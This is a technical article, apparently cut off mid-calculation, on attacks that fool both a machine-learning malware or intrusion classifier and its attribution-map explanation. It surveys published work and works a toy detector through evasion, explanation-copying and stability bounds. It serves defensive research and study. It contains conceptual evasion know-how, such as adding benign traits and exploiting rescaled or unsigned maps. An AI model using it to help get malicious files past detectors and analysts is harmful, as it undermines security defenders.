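# Malicious inputs that fool both a security classifier and its explanation

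## Security classifiers, attribution maps and the analyst's check

Security software can use a machine learning model, called a classifier, to sort programs, documents and network traffic into malicious and benign. Many systems add an interpreter, which runs after the classifier and explains a single verdict, usually by scoring how much each feature of the input mattered. The full set of scores is called an attribution map. When the verdict is "benign", an analyst can use the map to check whether the reasons make sense.

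Attackers can alter a malicious input until the classifier labels it benign, which researchers call evasion. In a joint attack, the input also controls the attribution map, so the explanation gives the analyst no reason to doubt the wrong label. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, date the rapid growth of research on evasion from 2004. Research on joint attacks is more recent, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic study, which used image classifiers.

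### From a file to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so its designers have to decide what to measure. For *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt several published detectors, including one for Android apps and one for PDF documents. The Android detector inspects each app without running it. It collects what the app declares, such as the hardware it uses and the permissions it requests, and what its code contains, such as suspicious function calls and network addresses. Each item becomes an entry in a long vector. A neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on three quarters of a collection of 129,013 apps, turns the vector into a score. The PDF detector uses 135 features, including the number of sections and fonts, and converts them all to zeros and ones.

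An intrusion detector treats network traffic in much the same way. It usually classifies flows, where a flow is the set of packets that two machines exchange in one connection. Typical features are the flow's duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction.

Real detectors are too big to work through by hand. A toy one is not:

$$f(a,b,c) = \max(0,\; 3a + 2b - 6c)$$

Here *a* and *b* are suspicious traits, and *c* is a trait common in benign files. Each variable is 1 if the file has the trait and 0 if not. The detector flags any file that scores 1 or more. A file with both suspicious traits but not the benign one, (1,1,0), scores 5.

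### Evasion

The standard way to search for an evading input is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Zhang and colleagues take from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper that uses such inputs to train sturdier networks. The attacker picks a target label $c_t$ and a loss $\ell$ that is small when the classifier gives that label, then repeats one step:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x_0)}\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(i)}), c_t)\big)\Big)$$

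The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which changing each feature raises the loss. The step moves each feature by a small amount $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back into $B_\varepsilon(x_0)$, the set of inputs that differ from the original $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any feature. If the input is an image and $\varepsilon$ is small, a person will not notice the change.

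On the toy detector, the score can serve as the loss. Its gradient at (1,1,0) is (3, 2, −6), so one step lowers *a* and *b* by $\alpha$ and raises *c* by $\alpha$. The new score is 5 − 11$\alpha$, and the detector stops flagging the file once $\alpha$ exceeds 4/11.

That sum assumes a file can have 0.6 of a trait. Pixels can change by fractions, but a file either requests a permission or does not, and a malicious program that loses the traits it needs stops working. Requiring the change to be barely visible is therefore the wrong limit for malware. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, lists limits that fit better, such as letting the attacker change only some features, or turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. Under that last rule, the toy attacker can only add *c*, but this is enough, because 3 + 2 − 6 is −1 and the score falls to 0.

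PGD needs the model's gradient, so the attacker must have white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals. A query-only attacker sees only the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues assume white-box access to both the classifier and the interpreter. They argue that an attacker with query access can train a copy of the classifier and derive a copy of the interpreter from it.

### Four interpreters

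An interpreter *g* takes an input *x* and the classifier *f* and returns a map *m* = *g*(*x*; *f*), whose entry $m_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. Four methods recur in research on joint attacks.

**Gradient saliency** comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a paper on image classifiers. It takes the size of the derivative as the importance:

$$m_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

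Taking the derivative requires access to the model's internals and very little computation. For the toy file, the absolute values are (3, 2, 6), and the largest belongs to *c*, a trait the file does not have. The derivative measures how the score would react to a small change, not what produced the score. Warnecke and colleagues keep the sign, giving (3, 2, −6), which at least shows that more of *c* would lower the score.

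The derivative can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives no credit to the only feature.

**Integrated gradients (IG)** is their remedy. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing here", such as a black image or a vector of zeros. IG adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

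$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

On the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,0), the toy detector's gradient stays at (3, 2, −6). Multiplying each component by the distance its feature moves (1, 1 and 0) gives the map (3, 2, 0). The entries sum to 5, the difference between the file's score and the baseline's score. IG maps always sum to this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Like gradient saliency, IG needs the model's gradients, and it takes between 20 and 300 calls to the model to produce one map.

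**LIME** needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier, whatever is inside. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching off some of the features that are present, asks the classifier to score each copy, and fits a simple linear model *h* to the answers:

$$\min_{h}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - h(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(h)$$

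In this formula, *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the list of zeros and ones recording which features the copy kept, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The term $\Omega(h)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features in the explanation. The weights of *h* form the attribution map. The toy file has four possible copies, with scores 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the linear function 3*a* + 2*b* fits all four exactly. Trait *c* is absent from the file, so LIME never changes it and gives it no weight. According to Noppel, LIME by default makes about 2,000 queries per explanation.

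**SHAP** rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the score as the payout:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction weights each subset so that $\phi_i$ is the average effect of adding feature *i* over every order in which the features could be added. In the toy case, with missing features set to zero, *a* adds 3 and *b* adds 2 regardless of order, and *c* adds nothing. SHAP therefore gives (3, 2, 0), the same as IG. It also satisfies completeness.

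The sum runs over every subset of features, and the PDF detector's 135 features have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids computing the full sum. Like LIME, it scores a sample of altered copies and fits a linear model to the scores, but it weights the copies so that the result approximates Shapley values. It also needs only the model's outputs.

Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley formula is the only additive one with three reasonable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes *v* as given and somebody still has to decide how to represent a "missing" feature, so SHAP is less settled than the proof suggests. The same paper states that a feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution. This is also true of IG, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020)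 notes that a zero baseline therefore keeps every zero-valued feature off the map. In security data, most entries are zero for most files, so with a zero baseline neither method will ever show an analyst that a feature's absence is suspicious.

The maps change if the toy detector's user instead takes a typical benign file, (0,0,1), as the baseline. The score at the baseline is still 0, and the file (1,1,0) still scores 5. But SHAP now gives (1.5, 1, 2.5), and IG gives roughly (1.4, 0.9, 2.7). Both maps sum to 5, and in both the missing *c* is now the main reason for suspicion, although neither the file nor the detector has changed. Unless stated otherwise, the toy detector's baseline is (0,0,0).

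Real interpreters produce explanations that conflict more sharply. Warnecke and colleagues ran several interpreters on a system that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. For one snippet, LIME counted two variables as evidence against the system's verdict, while another method counted the same variables as evidence for it.

### The second line of defence

Ribeiro and colleagues argued for checking verdicts this way because people usually know something about the subject and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons. Their best example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not show. For one post, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

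In security, the person checking a classifier's explanation is a malware or network analyst. In their survey *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that 58% of the studies they reviewed used explanations to help such analysts make decisions. Only 14% of the cases included a user study, so researchers more often assume that analysts can check explanations well than measure whether they can.

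A program can also do the checking. It stores the maps of many files known to be benign, computes how far a new file's map lies from them, and raises an alarm when the distance is too great. In the toy world, a benign file (0, 0, 1) scores 0, and both IG and SHAP give it the map (0, 0, 0). If a file arrived with the label "benign" and a map like (3, 2, 0), the program would flag it because its map lies far from the benign one.

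Both versions of the check assume that an input that fools the classifier also produces an odd explanation. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this when they ran ordinary PGD against an image classifier. The resulting maps looked plainly different from those of the untouched images. The researchers measured the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as plausible. PGD scored 0.21 and 0.29 for two of their interpreters. Noppel reports something similar for backdoors, behaviours planted in a model that appear only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Explanations tend to highlight the trigger, and some defences look for this.

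The image result is weaker support than it seems because Zhang and colleagues could compare each altered picture with the original. A defender has only the file that arrived and must judge its attribution map against a general idea of what benign maps look like.

Analysts may have only a loose idea of what a normal explanation looks like. In all four security systems they tested, Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions, so an explanation can look strange even when there is no attack. An analyst who expects sensible explanations will raise false alarms, while one who is used to strange ones will probably miss more attacks. Analysts also have limited time. Warnecke and colleagues observe that a person can take in a whole image but cannot investigate a large set of features, so a useful map has to highlight only a few.

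The assumption also describes attackers who do not consider the explanation. Noppel argues that when attackers do consider it, providing an explanation can leave a system worse off than providing none, because operators may accept an explanation that looks good without further scrutiny. How well the checks work against such attackers has to be tested by experiment.

### Classes of attack

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) sorts attacks by the attacker's intended effect on the prediction and the explanation.

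| Class | Prediction | Explanation | What it would mean for a malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | altered | ignored | The file passes as benign, and its map may give it away |
| Explanation-preserving | altered | preserved | The file passes as benign and keeps the map it had before |
| Prediction-preserving | preserved | altered | The alarm still sounds, but the map points to the wrong features |
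| Dual | altered | altered | The file passes as benign with a different map |

Preserving both is no attack. Noppel's later dissertation adds a further class, explanation-only, for attackers who do not care what happens to the prediction.

Joint attacks, which produce a wrong label and a controlled explanation, can be explanation-preserving or dual. Much of the literature on fooling explanations covers neither kind. Of the ten common attacks that Baniecki and Biecek list, only two include a changed prediction in their definition, and both are backdoors. The attack they call the most common changes the map but not the prediction, so it can waste an analyst's time but does not get malware past a detector.

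Noppel and Wressnegger write each class as a sum of two terms for the attacker to minimise, one for the prediction and one for the explanation. Let *x* be the original input, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one and *d* a distance between maps. In an explanation-preserving attack the second term is

$$d\big(g(\tilde{x}),\, g(x)\big)$$

which is small when the map has hardly moved. In a dual attack the attacker may simply want the map to be different, or may want it to match a particular target map $r_t$. In the targeted case the term is

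$$d\big(g(\tilde{x}),\, r_t\big)$$

### Keeping its own map, or looking benign

Zhang and colleagues' attack on image classifiers starts from a harmless picture, such as a photograph of a skin lesion. The classifier labels it correctly, and the map highlights the part that a doctor would expect. The attacker alters the picture to change the label and tries to keep the map the same, because the original map will reassure whoever looks at it. The method can aim for any target map, but the main tests measure success by closeness to the original. Zhang and colleagues call the starting picture the "benign input", meaning that nobody has tampered with it. Security readers may take "benign" to mean "not malicious", but nothing in these experiments is malicious to begin with.

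A malware author starts from a malicious file whose attribution map, (3, 2, 0), highlights both suspicious traits. If the attacker caused the classifier to give the wrong label but preserved this map, the analyst would still see the evidence against the file.

With the toy detector, the attacker could not preserve the original map. IG and SHAP satisfy completeness, so the entries of the map must sum to the score, and a map that sums to 5 cannot belong to a file that scores below 1. This conflict is mostly absent from image studies. Gradient saliency maps need not sum to the score, and image interpreters commonly explain whichever class the classifier has chosen, so when the label changes, they explain a different score.

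The malware author wants the malicious file to produce the map of a typical benign file. If $x_b$ is such a benign file, the target is $r_t = g(x_b)$. Noppel and Wressnegger call this a dual attack with a target explanation. They recommend testing attacks with targets of this kind, because a map taken from a real sample is certain to be plausible. They also warn that some target maps, such as one that assigns zero to every feature, may be impossible to reach.

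It is hard to say in general which of the two aims is easier. The image attacker starts with the right attribution map and must preserve it while changing the label. The malware author starts far from the goal and has tighter limits on what can change, but needs to resemble only one of many benign files.

Several image studies measure the similarity between the maps before and after the attack, and count high similarity as success. For a malware author, high similarity would mean failure, because the file would still have its incriminating map. An experiment on malware has to measure instead how close the new map is to those of real benign files, and whether the altered file still works as its author intended. For the toy detector, success would be a file that keeps *a* and *b*, scores below 1 and has a map close to (0, 0, 0).

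## Theory: when a prediction and its explanation can be fooled together

To produce such a file, an attacker has to control the score and the attribution map together. Zhang and colleagues first state the problem strictly: among all inputs that get the target label $c_t$ from the classifier and the target map $m_t$ from the interpreter, find the one closest to the original. Real networks make both conditions too irregular to handle directly, so the researchers turn them into penalties:

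$$\min_{x}\;\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(g(x;f), m_t\big) \qquad \text{subject to } \Delta(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon$$

The prediction loss $\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}$ is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The interpretation loss $\ell_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the squared distance between the input's map and the target map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula describes ordinary evasion. The distance $\Delta$ is the largest change to any one feature. The target $m_t$ can be the original map or, for a malware author, the map of a benign file.

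Zhang and colleagues minimise the sum with PGD, which needs the gradient of the map. Gradient saliency is already a derivative, so its gradient is a second derivative. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, *z*) as the toy detector does. A function built from them consists of straight pieces, and on each piece the second derivative is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow to change the map. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a smooth approximation during the search. They also found it more efficient to run several hundred steps of ordinary evasion before including the map.

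### The toy detector at (1,1,1)

The attacker doesn't need to search for an attack on the toy detector, because adding *c* is the only available move. It changes (1,1,0) to (1,1,1) and lowers the score from 5 to 0, while the file keeps both suspicious traits.

**Gradient saliency.** The sum inside the maximum is 3 + 2 − 6 = −1. A slight change to any trait leaves it below zero, so the score stays at 0, every derivative is zero, and the map is (0, 0, 0).

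**IG.** The straight line from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the file passes through the points (*t*, *t*, *t*). At these points, the expression inside the maximum is 3*t* + 2*t* − 6*t* = −*t*, which is negative for every *t* above 0. The score is therefore flat along the line, and the map is again (0, 0, 0).

The benign file (0,0,1) has this same map under both methods. The attacker needed no extra work to match it, because the step that lowered the malicious file's score also emptied its map.

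**SHAP.** The detector's score is 3 with *a* alone, 2 with *b* alone and 5 with both. It is 0 for every combination that includes *c*, and 0 for none of the traits. The six orders in which the traits can arrive give these contributions:

| Order of adding | *a* adds | *b* adds | *c* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 3 | 2 | −5 |
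| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

SHAP's map is (1.5, 1, −2.5). It shows an analyst two suspicious traits pushing the score up and a benign trait cancelling them. SHAP shows this because it scores combinations without *c*, and IG's straight-line path does not include those combinations. Both maps sum to 0, the file's score, so both satisfy completeness.

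LIME falls in between, depending on how it weights the altered copies of the file. If it gives all eight equal weight, its linear fit has the same coefficients as SHAP, (1.5, 1, −2.5). If it counts only the file itself and the three copies that each lack one trait, the coefficients are (0, 0, −5). These show that *c* lowers the score, but not that the other two traits would raise it if *c* were absent.

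SHAP's success also depends on the baseline. Suppose the user fills in missing traits from the typical benign file (0,0,1). Trait *c* is then present in every combination, so every score is 0 and SHAP's map is (0, 0, 0). SHAP misses the attack in the altered file, even though it revealed the missing *c* in the unaltered malware with the same baseline.

Even with the zero baseline, the SHAP map is only a clue. A harmless file with traits *a* and *c* gets the map (1.5, 0, −1.5). If such files are common, a program that compares maps has to allow some positive scores for suspicious traits, so the altered malware stands out less.

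### The prediction-interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues expected the two parts of their objective to conflict, since one changes the prediction and the other keeps the explanation as the attacker wants it. They attribute the attack's success to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that an interpreter describes only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can manipulate the prediction and the explanation with some independence.

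The four image interpreters each leave out something different. Gradient saliency uses only the slope of the classifier's score at one point. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the network's last convolutional layer and does not test how changing the image affects the output. MASK looks for a small region whose removal lowers the score, and does not use the network's internal layers. RTS is a second neural network trained to predict maps, so its maps can misrepresent the classifier they are supposed to explain. An attacker only has to control what the chosen interpreter measures.

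Zhang and colleagues tested for a gap between prediction and explanation by running attacks whose target explanations were unrelated to the prediction. In some trials the target map was a patch of random shape and position. In others it came from a picture of an unrelated class, so the classifier would report one object while the map fitted another. If the prediction determined the explanation, these attacks should have failed, but nearly all of them changed the label, and the resulting maps were close to their targets.

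This is good evidence that the gap exists in image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the gap is more tentative, and they call it speculation. They support it with the finding that an input made to fool one interpreter rarely fools another, and the toy file that fools IG but not SHAP also fits it. But there is no particular reason to expect an attack tuned to one interpreter to work on a second. The attacker could add the second interpreter to the objective, so low transfer alone does not show that fooling both is hard.

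### How completeness ties the map to the score

For some interpreters the gap has a mathematical limit. Zhang and colleagues derive one for IG in a problem with two classes, where *f* is the probability of the class that the attacker wants. Let $u_i = x_{*,i} - x_{0,i}$ be the change the attacker makes to feature *i*, and let $v_i$ be the average derivative of *f* with respect to that feature along the straight line from the original $x_0$ to the altered input $x_*$. Adding up the change in *f* along the line gives

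$$f(x_*) - f(x_0) = \sum_i u_i v_i \;\le\; \sum_i |u_i v_i|$$

The inequality holds because no number is larger than its absolute value. Each product $u_i v_i$ is also the IG attribution that feature *i* would get with the original input as the baseline. The right-hand side is therefore the total size of an attribution map, and the prediction cannot change by more than that total.

Security software shows analysts a different map, however. It explains the file that arrived and is computed from a fixed baseline such as all zeros. Zhang and colleagues use the earlier map as a stand-in because the difference between two displayed maps is hard to calculate directly. In the toy case, the stand-in and the actual difference assign the change to different features. Only *c* changes between (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), so the stand-in is (0, 0, −5), but the displayed map goes from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 0),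 a change of (−3, −2, 0).

A similar inequality does hold for displayed maps. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, use it as a step in a longer proof. Let *m* be the map of the original file *x*, and $\tilde{m}$ the map of the altered file $\tilde{x}$. By completeness, each map sums to its file's score minus the baseline's score. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the baseline:

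$$|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)| = \Big|\sum_i (\tilde{m}_i - m_i)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |\tilde{m}_i - m_i| = \|\tilde{m} - m\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. It is never smaller than the change in score. The argument applies to IG, SHAP and any other interpreter that satisfies completeness, provided that both maps use the same baseline, explain the same score and keep the signs of their entries.

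In the toy attack, the score falls by 5. The IG map changes by 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the SHAP map by 1.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 5. Both changes are exactly the minimum, but only the new SHAP map reveals the attack.

An attacker who must keep the original map faces an obstacle, because lowering the toy score from 5 to below 1 requires changing the map by more than 4 in total, and its entries add up to only 5.

The inequality does not protect against a malware author who copies a benign file's map. The altered file and the benign file both have low scores, so the minimum distance the inequality requires between their maps is close to zero. In the toy case that minimum is exactly zero, and under IG the attacker achieves it. Completeness even helps the attacker a little, because two files with equal scores must have maps with equal sums.

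### How much room the inequality leaves

The bound implies that a large change in the score requires a large change in the map. However, the map can change a lot while the score stays the same, because increases and decreases cancel in the sum. For example, the toy files (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) both score 0, but their SHAP maps are 5 apart.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) encountered this cancellation in *Robust Attribution Regularization* while designing a method to train networks whose explanations are stable. The method penalises the IG attributions between a training input and its worst nearby variant. If the penalty is the plain sum of the attributions, completeness makes it equal to the change in the training loss, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs built to fool it. Individual attributions can then still change a lot as long as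 they cancel out. Summing their absolute values instead prevents this cancellation.

Chen and colleagues prove that the two penalties are the same for networks with one layer. The worst variant shifts every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so the attributions all have the same sign and do not cancel. With more layers, the penalties can differ, and a network that resists evasion may still have explanations that are easy to change.

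The bound may be loose even for an attacker who wants to keep the original map. Zhang and colleagues point out that a successful attack may need to change the prediction by much less than the change an observer would tolerate in the map. If a toy file scored 1.2, the attacker would need to lower the score by only a little over 0.2. A map can also contain large entries of both signs. If the positive entries add up to 100 and the negative ones to −95, the score is 5 above the baseline. Erasing that difference takes a change of 5 in a map whose entries total 195 in absolute size.

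The choice of distance also matters. Zhang and colleagues' objective uses the squared Euclidean distance, which is small when many entries each change slightly. If a change in score is spread evenly over all 50,176 entries of a map for one of their 224-by-224-pixel pictures, the Euclidean distance is 1/224 of the L1 distance. An attacker can therefore satisfy the inequality and still keep the squared Euclidean distance small.

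### Displays that remove the limit

Three common ways of showing a map remove the bound altogether.

Some explanation tools show only absolute values, as gradient saliency does by definition. If a detector's explanation map changes from (2.5, 2.5, 0) to (2.5, −2.5, 0), the sum drops from 5 to 0. That is enough to change the detector's verdict from malicious to benign, but a display without signs looks the same in both cases.

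Others rescale each map, for example by dividing it by its largest entry so that the colours use the full range. The map (3, 2, 0) then becomes (1, 0.67, 0). So does (0.3, 0.2, 0), the map of a file that scores 0.5 and would pass the toy detector. Rescaling discards the sum of the entries, which is the only quantity that completeness fixes. Baniecki and Biecek note that people often use normalised attributions in practice, and that normalising two maps changes the Euclidean distance between them.

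Finally, many interpreters explain whichever class the classifier predicts. Suppose a detector gives the baseline 50% for each class, and calls a file malicious with 95% probability before the attack and benign with 95% probability after it. The first map explains the malicious class and the second explains the benign class. Both sum to 0.45, so they could be identical. If the interpreter had explained the malicious class both times, the maps would have summed to 0.45 and −0.45, so they would have differed by at least 0.9.

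A security product therefore makes it harder for an attacker to preserve the original map if it keeps the map's signs, does not rescale its values and always explains the malicious score. These choices do not necessarily hinder an attacker who copies a benign file's map, because that map is displayed in the same way.

### Comparing maps for two classes

Boopathy and colleagues use the same idea to dispute the claim that joint attacks on image classifiers are easy. In one of their examples, an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a monkey as a fish, which weakens the map for "monkey" and strengthens the map for "fish". Earlier studies compared maps for only one of the two classes, so the attacker could let the other map change.

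Their measure covers both. Let *y* be the true class, *y′* the class the attacker wants, and *I*(*x*, *c*) the map that explains class *c*. The discrepancy is

$$D(x,\tilde{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|I(x,y) - I(\tilde{x},y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y') - I(\tilde{x},y')\|_1\Big)$$

For any successful attack on an interpreter with completeness, they prove that

$$D(x,\tilde{x}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

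The proof applies the inequality for displayed maps to each class. The map for *y* must change by at least the fall in the score of *y*, and the map for *y′* by at least the rise in the score of *y′*. Before the attack *y* led by some margin, and afterwards *y′* is level or ahead, so the fall and the rise must add up to at least that margin. The average change across the two maps is therefore at least half the margin, which is larger when the classifier is more confident. If the monkey scores 8 and the fish 2 before the attack, any successful attack must change the two maps by at least 3 on average.

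The bound is fairly tight in practice. On a small network trained to read handwritten digits, the left-hand side had a median of 9.82 and the right-hand side 8.11. For small colour photographs, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. Boopathy and colleagues built attacks that minimised the discrepancy. With CAM on the colour photographs, the smallest normalised discrepancy they reached averaged 1.95 when they compared one class and 2.50 when they compared two. With IG, the averages were 4.95 and 4.98, so comparing a second class made almost no difference.

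The measure needs the original picture, so it is more useful as a penalty in training, where both versions are available. The defender does not know which class an attacker will aim for, so Boopathy and colleagues weight the wrong classes by the probability the classifier gives them. On the colour photographs, networks trained with this penalty classified 27% of attacked images correctly, against 17% for standard adversarial training and 6.5% for a penalty that compared only the true class. Those tests used ordinary evasion attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

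The second class adds no information for a malware detector with a single score. If the benign score is just the malicious score with its sign reversed, each class's IG map is the negative of the other's, and *D* reduces to the L1 distance between two displayed maps. The theorem then gives the same inequality as completeness, and it also fails to detect copied benign maps.

### Curvature

Completeness explains when the explanation map must change. Other work explains why the map can change so easily while the prediction stays nearly the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) studied prediction-preserving attacks on images. They altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the change was hard to see, and its map came to resemble that of a cat while the classifier's output stayed almost constant.

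The theory starts with the set of all inputs that give the same output, which is like a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Moving along the contour keeps the output the same, but the gradient changes direction wherever the contour bends. If the bend is sharp, a small change to the input can turn the gradient a long way, and the gradient map changes with it.

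ReLU networks have contours made of straight segments that meet at corners. In the words of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the attribution is "piecewise constant": it stays fixed along a segment and jumps at a corner. A function of two features is enough to show this:

$$f(u,v) = v + \max(0,\, u - v)$$

The function max(*u*, *v*) returns the larger of *u* and *v*. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are almost the same, and both score 1.01. Gradient saliency is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, so all the importance moves from *u* to *v*. IG with a zero baseline also jumps, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). Completeness does not prevent this, because both maps sum to 1.01.

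Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem about networks that replace the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives a sharp corner, close to the ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle bend. Let *h* be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs *p* and $p_0$ with the same output,

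$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the contour in the neighbourhood, *d* is the distance along the contour, and *C* depends on the network's weights. Two inputs can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding contour, which gives an attacker more room to change the explanation. Lowering $\beta$ tightens the bound. In the two-feature example with $\beta = 1$, the gradient map changes only from about (0.503, 0.497) to (0.497, 0.503).

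The theorem does not cover evasion, the type of attack that matters most for malware, because it compares inputs with the same output and evasion changes the output. It also requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive number, but the toy detector's gradient is zero at (1,1,1). A joint attack does not need curvature either. Wherever the toy detector's score is positive, its contours are flat and its gradient is (3, 2, −6). The attack moves the input out of that region to one where the score and the map are both zero.

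Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed both restrictions by bounding the gradient itself:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(\tilde{x})\| \;\le\; H^{*}\, L$$

$H^{*}$ is the largest possible size of the network's matrix of second derivatives, and *L* is the length of the path between the two inputs, along which the output may change. To make $H^{*}$ smaller, they trained networks with softplus units and with penalties on large weights and on the second derivatives. For ReLU networks, whose second derivatives do not exist at the corners, they derived a version of the bound that depends only on the weights.

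Smoothing also helps on the toy detector, though neither bound explains why. If the interpreter replaces the maximum with softplus with $\beta = 1$, the flat region is no longer flat. The signed gradient at (1,1,1) becomes (0.81, 0.54, −1.61), so both suspicious traits reappear. The gradient at the benign file (0,0,1) is close to zero, at (0.007, 0.005, −0.015), so a program could tell the two apart. Dividing each map by its largest entry would remove this difference, because both maps are multiples of (3, 2, −6).

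### Robustness that helps an attacker

The bounds on curvature and second derivatives limit how much an explanation can change. Many researchers call this kind of stability robustness, but Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the word for several different properties. Noppel and Wressnegger arranged the definitions in a hierarchy from strict to weak.

Each definition combines a restriction, which selects the pairs of inputs to compare, with a constraint on the maps of those pairs. The restriction can select pairs of nearby inputs, pairs with the same predicted class, pairs that meet both conditions, or all pairs. The constraint can require the maps to be equal, to differ by at most a fixed amount, or, under Lipschitz continuity, to differ by at most a constant *K* times the distance between the inputs. Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss three of the twelve resulting definitions as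 too strict to be useful, including one that would require every input to have the same explanation.

Some notions imply others. For example, if maps can differ by at most *K* times the distance between inputs, then inputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other have maps that differ by at most *K*$\delta$. Two of the implications hold only when the inputs form a continuous space, so they may fail for malware features that are either 0 or 1.

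The constraints also allow rescaling the maps by a positive factor before comparing them. The maps (3, 2, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, 0) therefore count as equal, although the first belongs to a toy file that scores 5 and the second to one that scores 0.5. This means a system can satisfy even the strictest constraint for two files on opposite sides of the detection threshold.

Six of the twelve notions compare only inputs with the same predicted class. This makes sense for images, since "why is this a dog?" and "why is this a cat?" are different questions and should be allowed different answers. These notions suit a defender who expects attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. The 2019 theorem on curvature belongs to this group. Evasion changes the label, so such a guarantee does not apply when comparing the malicious file before and after the attack.

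Dropping the class restriction covers such pairs, but the guarantee then prevents a small change to the input from changing the map much, even if the label flips. This is what an attacker who wants to keep the original map needs. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that a defender who enforces any of their notions supports explanation-preserving attackers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents an attack that forces a chosen label on a time series while keeping the explanation consistent with the original class, so a stable explanation does not show that the decision is stable.

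A guarantee of stability can even be perfectly correct for a file that has already evaded detection. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a method that finds the largest ball around an input in which a ReLU network stays on one straight piece. The gradient is constant inside the ball, so gradient saliency cannot change there. For the toy file (1,1,1), the nearest corner is the plane 3*a* + 2*b* − 6*c* = 0, at a distance of

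$$\frac{|3 + 2 - 6|}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 6^2}} = \frac{1}{7}$$

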